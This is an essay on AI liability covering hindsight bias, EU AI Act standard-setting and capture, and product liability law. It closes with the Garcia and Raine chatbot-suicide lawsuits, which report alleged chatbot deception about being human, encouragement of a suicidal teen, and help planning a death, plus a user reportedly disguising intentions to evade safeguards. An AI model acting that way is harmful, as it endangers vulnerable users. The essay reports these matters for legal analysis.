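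Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan reported an experiment with 84 German judges in 2016, which Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises. The judges read about a criminal case, but only some were told about the harm that followed. Those who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. The judges were young, with an average age of 31 and at most eight years of trial experience. More senior judges might do better, but professional training clearly did not remove the bias.

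### When the outcome is real evidence

Thinking worse of a product after an accident can be rational, because the accident is evidence about how safe the product was. In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) accepts that hindsight bias probably affects legal decisions, but argues that scholars have failed to separate it from this rational use of evidence.

Suppose a jury cannot tell from the technical evidence whether a delivery robot has a sound design, with a 1% annual risk of a serious accident, or a poor one, with a 10% risk. If the two seemed equally likely at first, ordinary statistical reasoning implies that an accident should raise the jury's confidence that the design was poor to 91%.

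However, the accident is evidence about the robot, not about what its maker could have known, so the inference is more useful in a strict liability claim about the design than in a negligence claim. In a negligence case, it can still help jurors decide which witness to believe. In the Duluth case, an engineer had warned the city about flooding and an official called him overzealous. A juror who trusted the engineer more after the flood was not wholly irrational.

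### Blame when a human shares control

In cases involving automated systems, jurors must also divide blame between a person and a machine, and their instincts may favour the manufacturer. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of a study that Awad and colleagues published in 2020, participants read about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human, and less than they would have blamed a fully autonomous car.

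Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology and its makers, and suggested that regulators might have to compensate for this. The jury in *Benavides* did not absolve Tesla. It put two-thirds of the fault on the driver but also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The study's participants had read short descriptions of a crash, whereas the jury had heard weeks of evidence about what Tesla knew.

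Doctors who use AI share control more loosely, because the software advises and the doctor decides. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, they showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Juries may therefore be more likely to hold a doctor liable for rejecting unusual advice than the law of medical custom implies. In a real trial, though, experts would tell the jurors what other doctors do.

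Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved and about 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% sided with the patient. That figure fell to about 49% when jurors also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, although this information helped the radiologist less in the cancer case.

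Some facts, such as an ignored alarm, seem more important once one knows the outcome. If nine in ten of a tool's alarms are false, a radiologist who overrules one will usually be right, but patients don't sue over the alarms she was right to overrule. Hospitals should probably measure the false alarm rate before anyone sues, since it seems to be one of the few pieces of information that help jurors judge the decision from the radiologist's position at the time.

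### Would a language model make a better juror?

Some lawyers have wondered whether AI models could help decide what is reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 26 language models and 500 people. They asked, for example, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and what share of its profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features. About half the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest gave an ideal one. The models answered each question 20 times and gave only reasonable figures.

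The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones, but they varied much less. Nearly every model gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice. The models' answers also tended to favour companies and the government. For the carmaker, their median answer was 5% of profits, compared with 15% for people. For how long it is reasonable to detain an immigrant before deportation, the models answered 90 days and people answered ten. Overall, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people.

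This uniformity is a problem for anyone who wants to replace a jury with a model, because twelve copies of a model will mostly repeat one another instead of arguing, as jurors can, about how much a carmaker should spend. A developer that asked a chatbot how much safety spending was reasonable might also get a lower figure than a jury would give. But the questions were brief and gave little context, and none involved an accident, so the study does not show whether models show hindsight bias.

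### How courts already adapt

Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, argues that American courts have largely adapted to hindsight bias without psychologists having to point it out, although research of this kind often ends with a call to reform the courts. Since no practical method gets people to ignore an outcome, courts either keep from the jury information that nobody could have had before the accident, or judge the defendant by a norm that already existed then.

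Custom and safety regulations can supply such a norm, much as the other masters' decisions to take shelter did in *The T.J. Hooper*. A written standard can also supply one if it predates the accident and addresses the precaution in dispute. A test with a pass mark would be more useful than a process standard, which rarely addresses a particular precaution and so would still leave the jury to judge it in hindsight.

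*Torts and Innovation*, a law review essay, argues that relying on custom disadvantages innovators and favours firms that copy conventional technology. A company with a new and safer method can't point to anyone else who uses it, so the company has less protection if something goes wrong.

The main example of keeping information from the jury is the rule on later repairs. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a safety measure that the defendant took after the accident to prove negligence or a defect. Without this rule, jurors might treat the repair as an admission of fault, and companies might hesitate to make repairs. The plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that the measure was feasible if the defendant disputes it. For example, if a chatbot developer claims that a safeguard was technically impossible, the plaintiff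 could show that the developer added it a month later. State rules differ, and California's does not apply to strict liability claims. Even where a rule excludes the evidence, jurors who use the chatbot may notice the change themselves.

The state-of-the-art defence, which Florida allows, moves the comparison back to the time of manufacture. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, generally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For products that the manufacturer still controls, for instance through software updates, the relevant period continues after the sale. The defence helps less when one obscure paper described the danger than when the knowledge did not exist, because the paper will seem far more prominent after the accident than it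 did before.

A more radical idea is to split the trial, so that the jury decides whether the defendant was careful before it learns what happened. Courts often separate liability from damages, but Kamin and Rachlinski knew of no court that had split a trial to hide the outcome. Jurors would also guess from being called to a trial that there had been an accident. In Germany the idea seems impossible, partly because negligence offences require a harm that the defendant could foresee, so the court has to know what the harm was. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest hiding the outcome from expert witnesses instead. An engineer could review a driving system's design documents and test results from before the crash and list the weaknesses she would have fixed. This seems the most practical of the proposals, although it would not work for a crash that had been widely reported.

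Rachlinski admits that the law's existing adaptations to hindsight bias can go too far. Excluding evidence of later repairs removes some relevant information, and since hindsight usually helps plaintiffs, correcting for it while ignoring other biases could favour defendants. He also found that judges are better at spotting the bias in juries than in themselves. In disputes over trust investments, which judges usually decide without a jury, they had long judged trustees by how the investments turned out. Admiralty judges may also overlook their own bias, and so may judge the owner of an autonomous ship in hindsight.

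### When foresight is the problem

All these remedies assume that the estimate made before the accident was the better one. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that it may not have been. Their committee members could have had a foresight bias, the feeling that what has not happened yet will not happen.

There is some evidence that hindsight can keep people from noticing their own overconfidence. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. More of the events they had considered very unlikely took place than their estimates implied. Afterwards, they remembered giving the events that happened higher probabilities than they really had. A standards committee could likewise dismiss a rare failure and later believe that it had seen the failure coming, which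 would give it little reason to change how it estimates risk.

Rachlinski notes that even experts who design complex systems commonly fail to foresee how those systems can go wrong. If a committee estimated the risk in the $50 million example at 2% when the available evidence supported 5%, the expected loss was $2.5 million, and the $2 million safeguard was worth buying. A jury that judged the risk at 6.7% in hindsight would then be closer to the truth than the committee. But the same jury would also condemn a developer whose 2% estimate was correct, and it cannot easily tell which estimates were correct.

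Civil engineers allow for their own poor estimates by calculating how much support a building needs and multiplying it by a safety factor, which Rachlinski puts at between three and eight. An AI committee could similarly treat a 2% risk as 6%, which would be enough to require the $2 million safeguard. Choosing the factor would be difficult, because engineers have a long record of buildings that stood or fell, while the committees writing AI standards have very few comparable cases.

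## Who writes the standards: the European AI committee and the problem of capture

In an American tort case, a written standard is usually one piece of evidence among many. The EU's AI Act gives some standards a much firmer legal effect, so it matters more who writes them. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, does this work. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and critics think too many of them work for technology companies.

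### What a company gains by following a standard

The European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a standard covers, and the presumption begins only when the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. It matters most for high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software for hiring or law enforcement.

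Companies can ignore the standards, but then they have to do more to prove that they comply. If a maker of hiring software devises its own way of managing risk, it has to document the method and produce evidence that it satisfies every requirement. If the maker follows the standard, an authority that doubts the software has to show where it falls short. Some makers of biometric systems gain more, because they may assess their own products if they apply the harmonised standards but must otherwise use an independent assessor. Hurwitz and Lu even say that companies can be sure of complying only by following the adopted standards. Most companies will probably follow them, which gives JTC 21 a lot of power even though the standards are formally voluntary.

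### EN 18286, from request to Official Journal

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its effect. A quality management system is a set of procedures for controlling how a company designs, tests and monitors its products. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

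The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, and adopting it would have saved much work. But the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A new project won approval in October 2024.

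National bodies had twelve weeks from 30 October 2025 to vote and comment on the draft quality management standard. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, could comment but not vote. A final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision on it.

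That effect is still uncertain. In its original wording, Article 40 creates a presumption about the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, but Article 17, which requires a quality management system, is in Section 3. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies also leaves out Article 17, describing the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Smith wrote that the standard would "hopefully" create a presumption for Article 17. The Commission probably thinks it does, since it would otherwise have had little reason to cite the standard, but a court could read the text more narrowly.

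### What a developer has to do

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft sent to the national bodies, sets out detailed procedures. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to write down what the software is for, find out which legal requirements apply, and turn them into testable ones. Senior managers would have to make particular people responsible for each task. The company would also need procedures for checking its suppliers, such as the firm that provides the underlying language model, and for tracking which version each customer has. It would have to monitor the software until nobody used it. If the software contributed to someone's death, the company would have to tell the authorities within ten days.

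EN 18286 is a process standard, much like ISO 14971 for medical devices, and the draft contains no pass mark for the software itself. The company must test the software against "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures", but it chooses the limits. One company might accept a gap of two percentage points between the error rates for men and women, and another might accept eight. Both could have a conforming quality management system if they documented their choices properly. Other standards in the series, on bias and accuracy, may narrow the choice.

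The draft's least demanding provisions concern the people a system affects. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft says only that a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. An example beneath that clause calls it "essential" to consult workers about software that recruits or manages them, but an example cannot create a requirement. A confidential channel for staff to report concerns is also optional. The national bodies' comments may have changed some of these details before publication.

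### A late programme and a postponed law

The committee missed its April 2025 deadline, and the Commission set a new one of August 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked for a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the final vote if the national bodies had supported it in the first vote. The committee would then address their comments only in the next version of the standard. EN 18286 seems to have had its final vote anyway.

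Most of the important standards are still unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national bodies only in May 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue lists expected publication dates of January 2027 for *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, and May 2027 for *prEN 18229-1*, on logging.

These delays have already changed the law. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, late standards and late preparations by national governments made compliance harder than expected. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission took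 three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If it takes as long to cite the logging standard, companies will have only about three months to adapt before December 2027.

A slow committee can therefore postpone a law that the European Parliament has already passed, and the companies that must obey the law benefit from the delay. There is no good evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee's secretariat pointed to the complexity of the subject and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

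But commercial interests can slow a committee down even when nobody plans to delay it. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the engineers who write the internet's technical standards. He linked a slowdown in their work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would profit as the internet became commercial.

### Who sits on the committee

The best-known count of JTC 21's participants comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it was looking for corporate influence. It identified 143 participants and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Another 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society.

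These figures are uncertain because the Observatory found fewer than half of the 300 or more experts that ITU reports. If the committee has exactly 300 members, the share who work for a company or consultancy could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the missing experts do, to 79%, if all of them do. The true share is presumably well inside this range, but the experts who are easiest to find may not be typical, since consultants have a reason to advertise their committee work. It is also unclear whom the consultants represent, because the same consultant might advise a technology company one month and a ministry the next.

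CEN and CENELEC reply that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation, and that a special task group runs workshops and surveys to bring in more people. This is a fair answer to the complaint that outsiders cannot join, but weaker evidence of how much influence they have once they do. The European Commission (2025), replying to the Observatory's questions, wrote that several EU officials follow the discussions and that it is involved "much more than usual".

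Nobody outside can settle the argument, because the two bodies do not publish a list of members. The Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's role. In its defence, the Commission pointed out, among other points, that it had answered the Observatory's questions in January 2025 and met two of its representatives a week later. That helped the Observatory, but a public list would have helped everyone and taken little effort.

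Academic research supports the general worry about capture more than the exact figure. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, also puts the corporate share at over half and names Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, but it may be repeating the Observatory's count. It adds that taking part is often prohibitively expensive. Christine Galvagna's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a report for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, similarly found that civil-society groups struggled to spare the time and money, and often lacked experience of technical standards.

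### Does industry control the result?

Regulatory capture means control of the process by the firms that the rules are supposed to bind, and holding most of the seats does not by itself give firms that control. As at ISO, national bodies rather than companies vote on European standards. The Commission also excluded from its request ETSI, a third European standards body in which companies can vote directly. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a multinational can send employees to several national committees to make the same argument in each.

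The need for consensus is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because companies can use it to resist a strict requirement as easily as trade unions can use it to resist a weak one. There is no standard while the committee is still arguing, and so far the lack of standards has led to later deadlines rather than stricter rules.

The Commission is probably the strongest check. Its AI Office takes part in the working groups, and the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*. If the committee fails to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which have the same legal effect. The AI Office's objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is good evidence that this supervision matters, because many companies would have found it cheaper to reuse a certificate they already had or were working towards.

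Consumer groups had some influence too. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and it welcomed the result. An organisation that has worked on a text for years has some reason to praise it, but ANEC would probably have protested if companies had dictated the standard. The weak wording on consultation does not prove capture either, because Article 17 does not require providers to consult anyone and so gave the drafters little legal basis for making consultation compulsory.

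The evidence therefore shows that industry supplies much of the expertise and that the process is too secretive, but not that companies control it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) makes a better argument, which is that the EU has never before used harmonised standards to implement rules on fundamental rights. Engineers can measure how much of a chemical leaks out of a toy, but how much worse a hiring system should be allowed to perform for one ethnic group than for another is a political question. Even a perfectly balanced committee would have no more right to answer it than JTC 21 does.

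### Boiler parts and plastic pipes

Two American antitrust cases show how companies have captured committees. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A smaller company, Hydrolevel, was starting to win customers with a version that cut off the fuel after a short delay. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Nearly every state had made this code law.

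James and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay complied with the code. The chairman then wrote the answer himself without putting it to a vote. It implied that a delay was dangerous, and ASME sent it on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller used the answer to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even if ASME had gained nothing from their actions.

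*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about the pipes that protect electrical wiring in buildings. A maker of plastic pipes had asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow them in taller buildings under its electrical code, and the association's expert panel had agreed. The proposal still needed a majority at the 1980 annual meeting. Steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

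The steel companies had not broken any of the association's rules. They argued that because so many states and cities adopted the code, they were in effect lobbying governments, which American antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the association was a private body and some of the people voting had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out.

Two well-placed people were enough at ASME, and the steel companies won only after the experts had voted against them, so neither scheme depended on holding most of the seats on an expert committee. Counting heads, as the Observatory did, would not have revealed either one. Nobody can buy votes at an open meeting of JTC 21, but a small group finishing delayed drafts needs watching, and so will whoever later answers companies' questions about what the standards mean.

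Antitrust law is also limited as a check on AI safety standards. In both cases a competitor had lost sales and could afford to sue, but no competitor has a reason to complain about a lenient safety requirement that suits every company. Competition authorities can occasionally act instead. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Without an insider like that, authorities would find it hard to tell a secret agreement from an ordinary compromise in a working group.

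### Are harmonised standards law?

In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard even though a private organisation had written it. An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the rock swelled and damaged the building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret that standard. The Court reasoned that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because the Commission requests it, supervises the work and publishes the reference that gives it legal effect.

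The builder's case also shows the limits of the presumption of conformity. The Court held that a product's presumed fitness for use under EU law did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the rock was good enough under sales law. The presumption exists mainly so that goods can move freely between countries, and it does not decide private disputes. This was a contract case, but similar reasoning would probably apply to a tort claim over AI. If so, Article 40 differs less from American tort law than it first appears, because following the standards gives a European company a good deal of protection against regulators but much less against the people it injures.

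If standards are part of the law, people should arguably be able to read them without paying. Public.Resource.Org and another non-profit group asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused because the standards bodies claim copyright and national bodies earn money by selling copies. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed these objections and required disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a standard.

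The ruling makes it easier to criticise a standard once it has legal effect, when changing it is hardest. It does not make the committee's meetings or membership list public. The national bodies run public consultations on drafts, and Greece's put the draft of EN 18286 online, but these consultations are not easy to find. One reader of Smith's article had to ask him whether outsiders could see the draft anywhere.

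### The new Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive connects these claims to the AI Act. If a claimant shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts a man with a heart attack at the bottom of the list, and he suffers permanent damage. If his lawyers can show that the system did not meet the Act's accuracy requirements, they do not need to prove that it was defective.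 The rule resembles negligence per se in American law, although the Directive concerns the product and not the manufacturer's care.

The link will be of little use at first. A company cannot break a requirement that does not apply yet, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements until nearly a year after the Directive takes effect. The delay in the standards has therefore weakened injured people's claims as well as the regulators' powers.

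Breaking a harmonised standard does not trigger the presumption, because the standard is voluntary. Breaking Article 17 might not trigger it either, since that article regulates how the company is organised and arguably not how safe the product is. Following a standard would not be a complete defence. The Directive excuses a defect that results from obeying a legal requirement, but following a standard is voluntary. BSI, the British standards body that sells *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), advertises that using it can "lower liability exposure". Good records may well help an honest company, but a court can order the company to disclose them, and they may show that it knew about the problem.

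The Directive will give rejected job applicants little help. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination alone, so applicants would have to rely on equality law.

The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. As Frattone (2022) explains in *Reasonable AI and Other Creatures*, it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume fault or causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs negligence claims. Frattone expects judges to rely on technical standards to decide how much care developers owed, and to treat a departure from a standard as possible evidence of negligence. American courts already use standards in much the same way.

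### Can companies capture the courts?

Courts are harder to capture than committees, but a company that is often sued has some influence over which cases end in a ruling. Marc Galanter explained how in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). An injured person usually goes to court once and wants compensation. A large company expects many similar cases, so it can settle the ones it would probably lose and fight the ones that might produce a useful ruling. Over time, published decisions will tend to favour the company even if every judge is fair.

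Tesla's history in Florida fits this pattern, whatever the company intended. It settled *Banner* only after winning an appeal on punitive damages, and other carmakers can still cite that ruling. Tesla declined to settle *Benavides*, which shows that companies sometimes misjudge which cases to settle.

Secrecy causes more direct harm, because it can hide a danger from other customers. For *Hidden Injustice* (2019), a series on secrecy in American courts, Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of lawsuits over defective products and found that judges had let evidence about public health and safety stay sealed in about half of them. Judges often agree to secrecy because both sides ask for it, and nobody in court represents the product's future users. The company wants to protect its reputation, and the plaintiff wants the money soon.

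Openly buying influence over a judge is rarer, but it has happened in the United States, where many states elect their judges. After a jury awarded $50 million against the coal company Massey Energy, its chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect a new justice to West Virginia's highest court. The justice joined a three-to-two majority that overturned the award. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should have stood aside. The West Virginia court heard the case again without him and still ruled for Massey, so the money may not have changed the result.

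This is difficult to do across a whole legal system. A lawsuit over an AI product could come before any of hundreds of judges, and an American jury disbands after a single case. Lawyers who specialise in suing manufacturers are also repeat players, with their own interest in favourable rulings and in documents from earlier cases. A trial can also expose information a committee would never see, such as DePuy's internal estimate of how many of its hip implants would fail.

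The new Product Liability Directive makes European courts a little more open by requiring each country to publish the final product liability judgments of its appeal and highest courts where people can easily find them online. The duty does not cover settlements, so companies can still keep their most embarrassing cases out of the published record by settling early.

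## The chatbot lawsuits: courts and the norms of conversation

The best-known American lawsuit over a chatbot ended in an early settlement. Megan Garcia brought it in October 2024 against Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Families, users and state governments have since brought dozens of related suits, most of them against OpenAI. The plaintiffs are asking American courts to decide how software should talk to vulnerable people, a subject on which standards committees had written very little.

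### Garcia's allegations

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some made by the company and others by users. The account below is Garcia's, as given in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A judge deciding whether a case can go ahead has to assume that the allegations are true, and no court ever tested Garcia's.

Sewell Setzer began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and also to one presented as a "licensed CBT therapist". The characters stuttered and appeared to type, and many insisted, when asked, that they were real people. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder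 and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character that he was coming home to it, and the character encouraged him. He died soon afterwards.

Garcia also sued Google. The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on an earlier language model, which Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start Character Technologies, and Google later supplied it with computing power. In August 2024, Google rehired them in a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

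### A ruling on speech "at this stage"

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the entire case. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, they cited many rulings that dismissed claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. They also argued that users have a right to receive what the characters write.

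Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she wanted the defendants to explain how a chatbot resembles a video game, which the First Amendment protects because it communicates ideas. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Barrett of the U.S. Supreme Court had asked whether a company makes any expressive choice when it leaves decisions to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output raised the same question, and was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at that stage. Courthouse News overstated her position when it reported that she had said language models are not speech.

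The law professor Goldman argued in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge was plainly wrong to doubt that a chatbot's output is speech. In Goldman's view, words strung together are speech by definition, and the judge could only have questioned who the speaker was. Goldman is probably right about the word "speech", but that would not settle the case, because a patient can sue over a doctor's advice even though it also consists of words.

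Another possible defence is Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own software writes the replies. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, although it was not among the main arguments in *Garcia*.

### Product or service?

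The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, which would rule out strict liability.

American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be similar to the charts. People use chatbots in both ways, for stories and for instructions.

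Conway similarly treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned its ideas or expressions. Garcia could therefore bring product claims over the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision that the Lyft app was a product when a plaintiff blamed its design for distracting a driver.

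Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The objection is strongest for the most important safeguard, which is stopping the characters from encouraging a suicidal child, because the company has to change what they write. An age check works the same way whatever they write. However, no author chose the sentences Sewell read. The company made such sentences likely through its choice of training methods and features, which is more like designing a product than publishing a book.

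Goldman also argued that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one online. In June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court weakened this argument by upholding a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. That decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from children, so it does not settle whether the government may require age checks for chatbots.

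### A duty to users

Under Florida law, a defendant normally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital might. Conway accepted that nobody at the company had custody of Sewell, but she found a duty because the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. This may be the broadest part of her ruling, since the same reasoning would cover almost any chatbot whose maker knows it can harm vulnerable users.

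She also allowed a negligence per se claim based on a Florida law that bans simulating sexual activity live online for a child under 16. Neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation could break that law, so she left the question for later. A deceptive practices claim survived because Garcia alleged that Sewell thought the characters were real. Garcia had not specifically alleged that he believed the therapist character held a licence, and a plaintiff who relies only on false credentials may need to show that the user believed them.

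The claims against Google also survived. Garcia could argue that Google had supplied a defective component and had knowingly helped put a dangerous product on the market. Goldman worries that any developer that lets others build on its model could now be strictly liable for what they make. Garcia's allegations were narrower, since she claimed that Google had built the original model and that its own staff had studied the dangers.

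### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco, alleging design defects and a failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* summarises their complaint. Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and that it helped him plan his death.

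In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This count and the figure of 1,275 could both be accurate. A reply urging someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide, so the larger figure does not show how many replies were harmful. Even 100 good replies would not excuse one that helped him plan.

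OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the company's statement that Adam had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used ChatGPT. This is a serious argument, and the Raines will have to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently. But they don't have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause, and anything Adam told ChatGPT about his history also made the danger easier to foresee.

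OpenAI's other main defence is misuse. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the filing, which lists "unforeseeable use" among the causes. In its terms of service, OpenAI restricted use by minors, prohibited use for self-harm and told users that they relied on ChatGPT at their own risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its safeguards.

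The terms of use seem a weak defence. People in distress will predictably talk about self-harm to a chatbot that is available all night, whatever they agreed to when they signed up, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. The claim that Adam disguised his intentions is a stronger defence, because a reasonable safeguard can still fail against someone determined to evade it. A jury would have to decide whether his earlier messages should have made the disguise apparent.

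The case has moved slowly. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate it with eleven other ChatGPT cases (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers still expected in October 2026 to add cases to the group. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT's design was defective.

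### What was in writing when the boys died?

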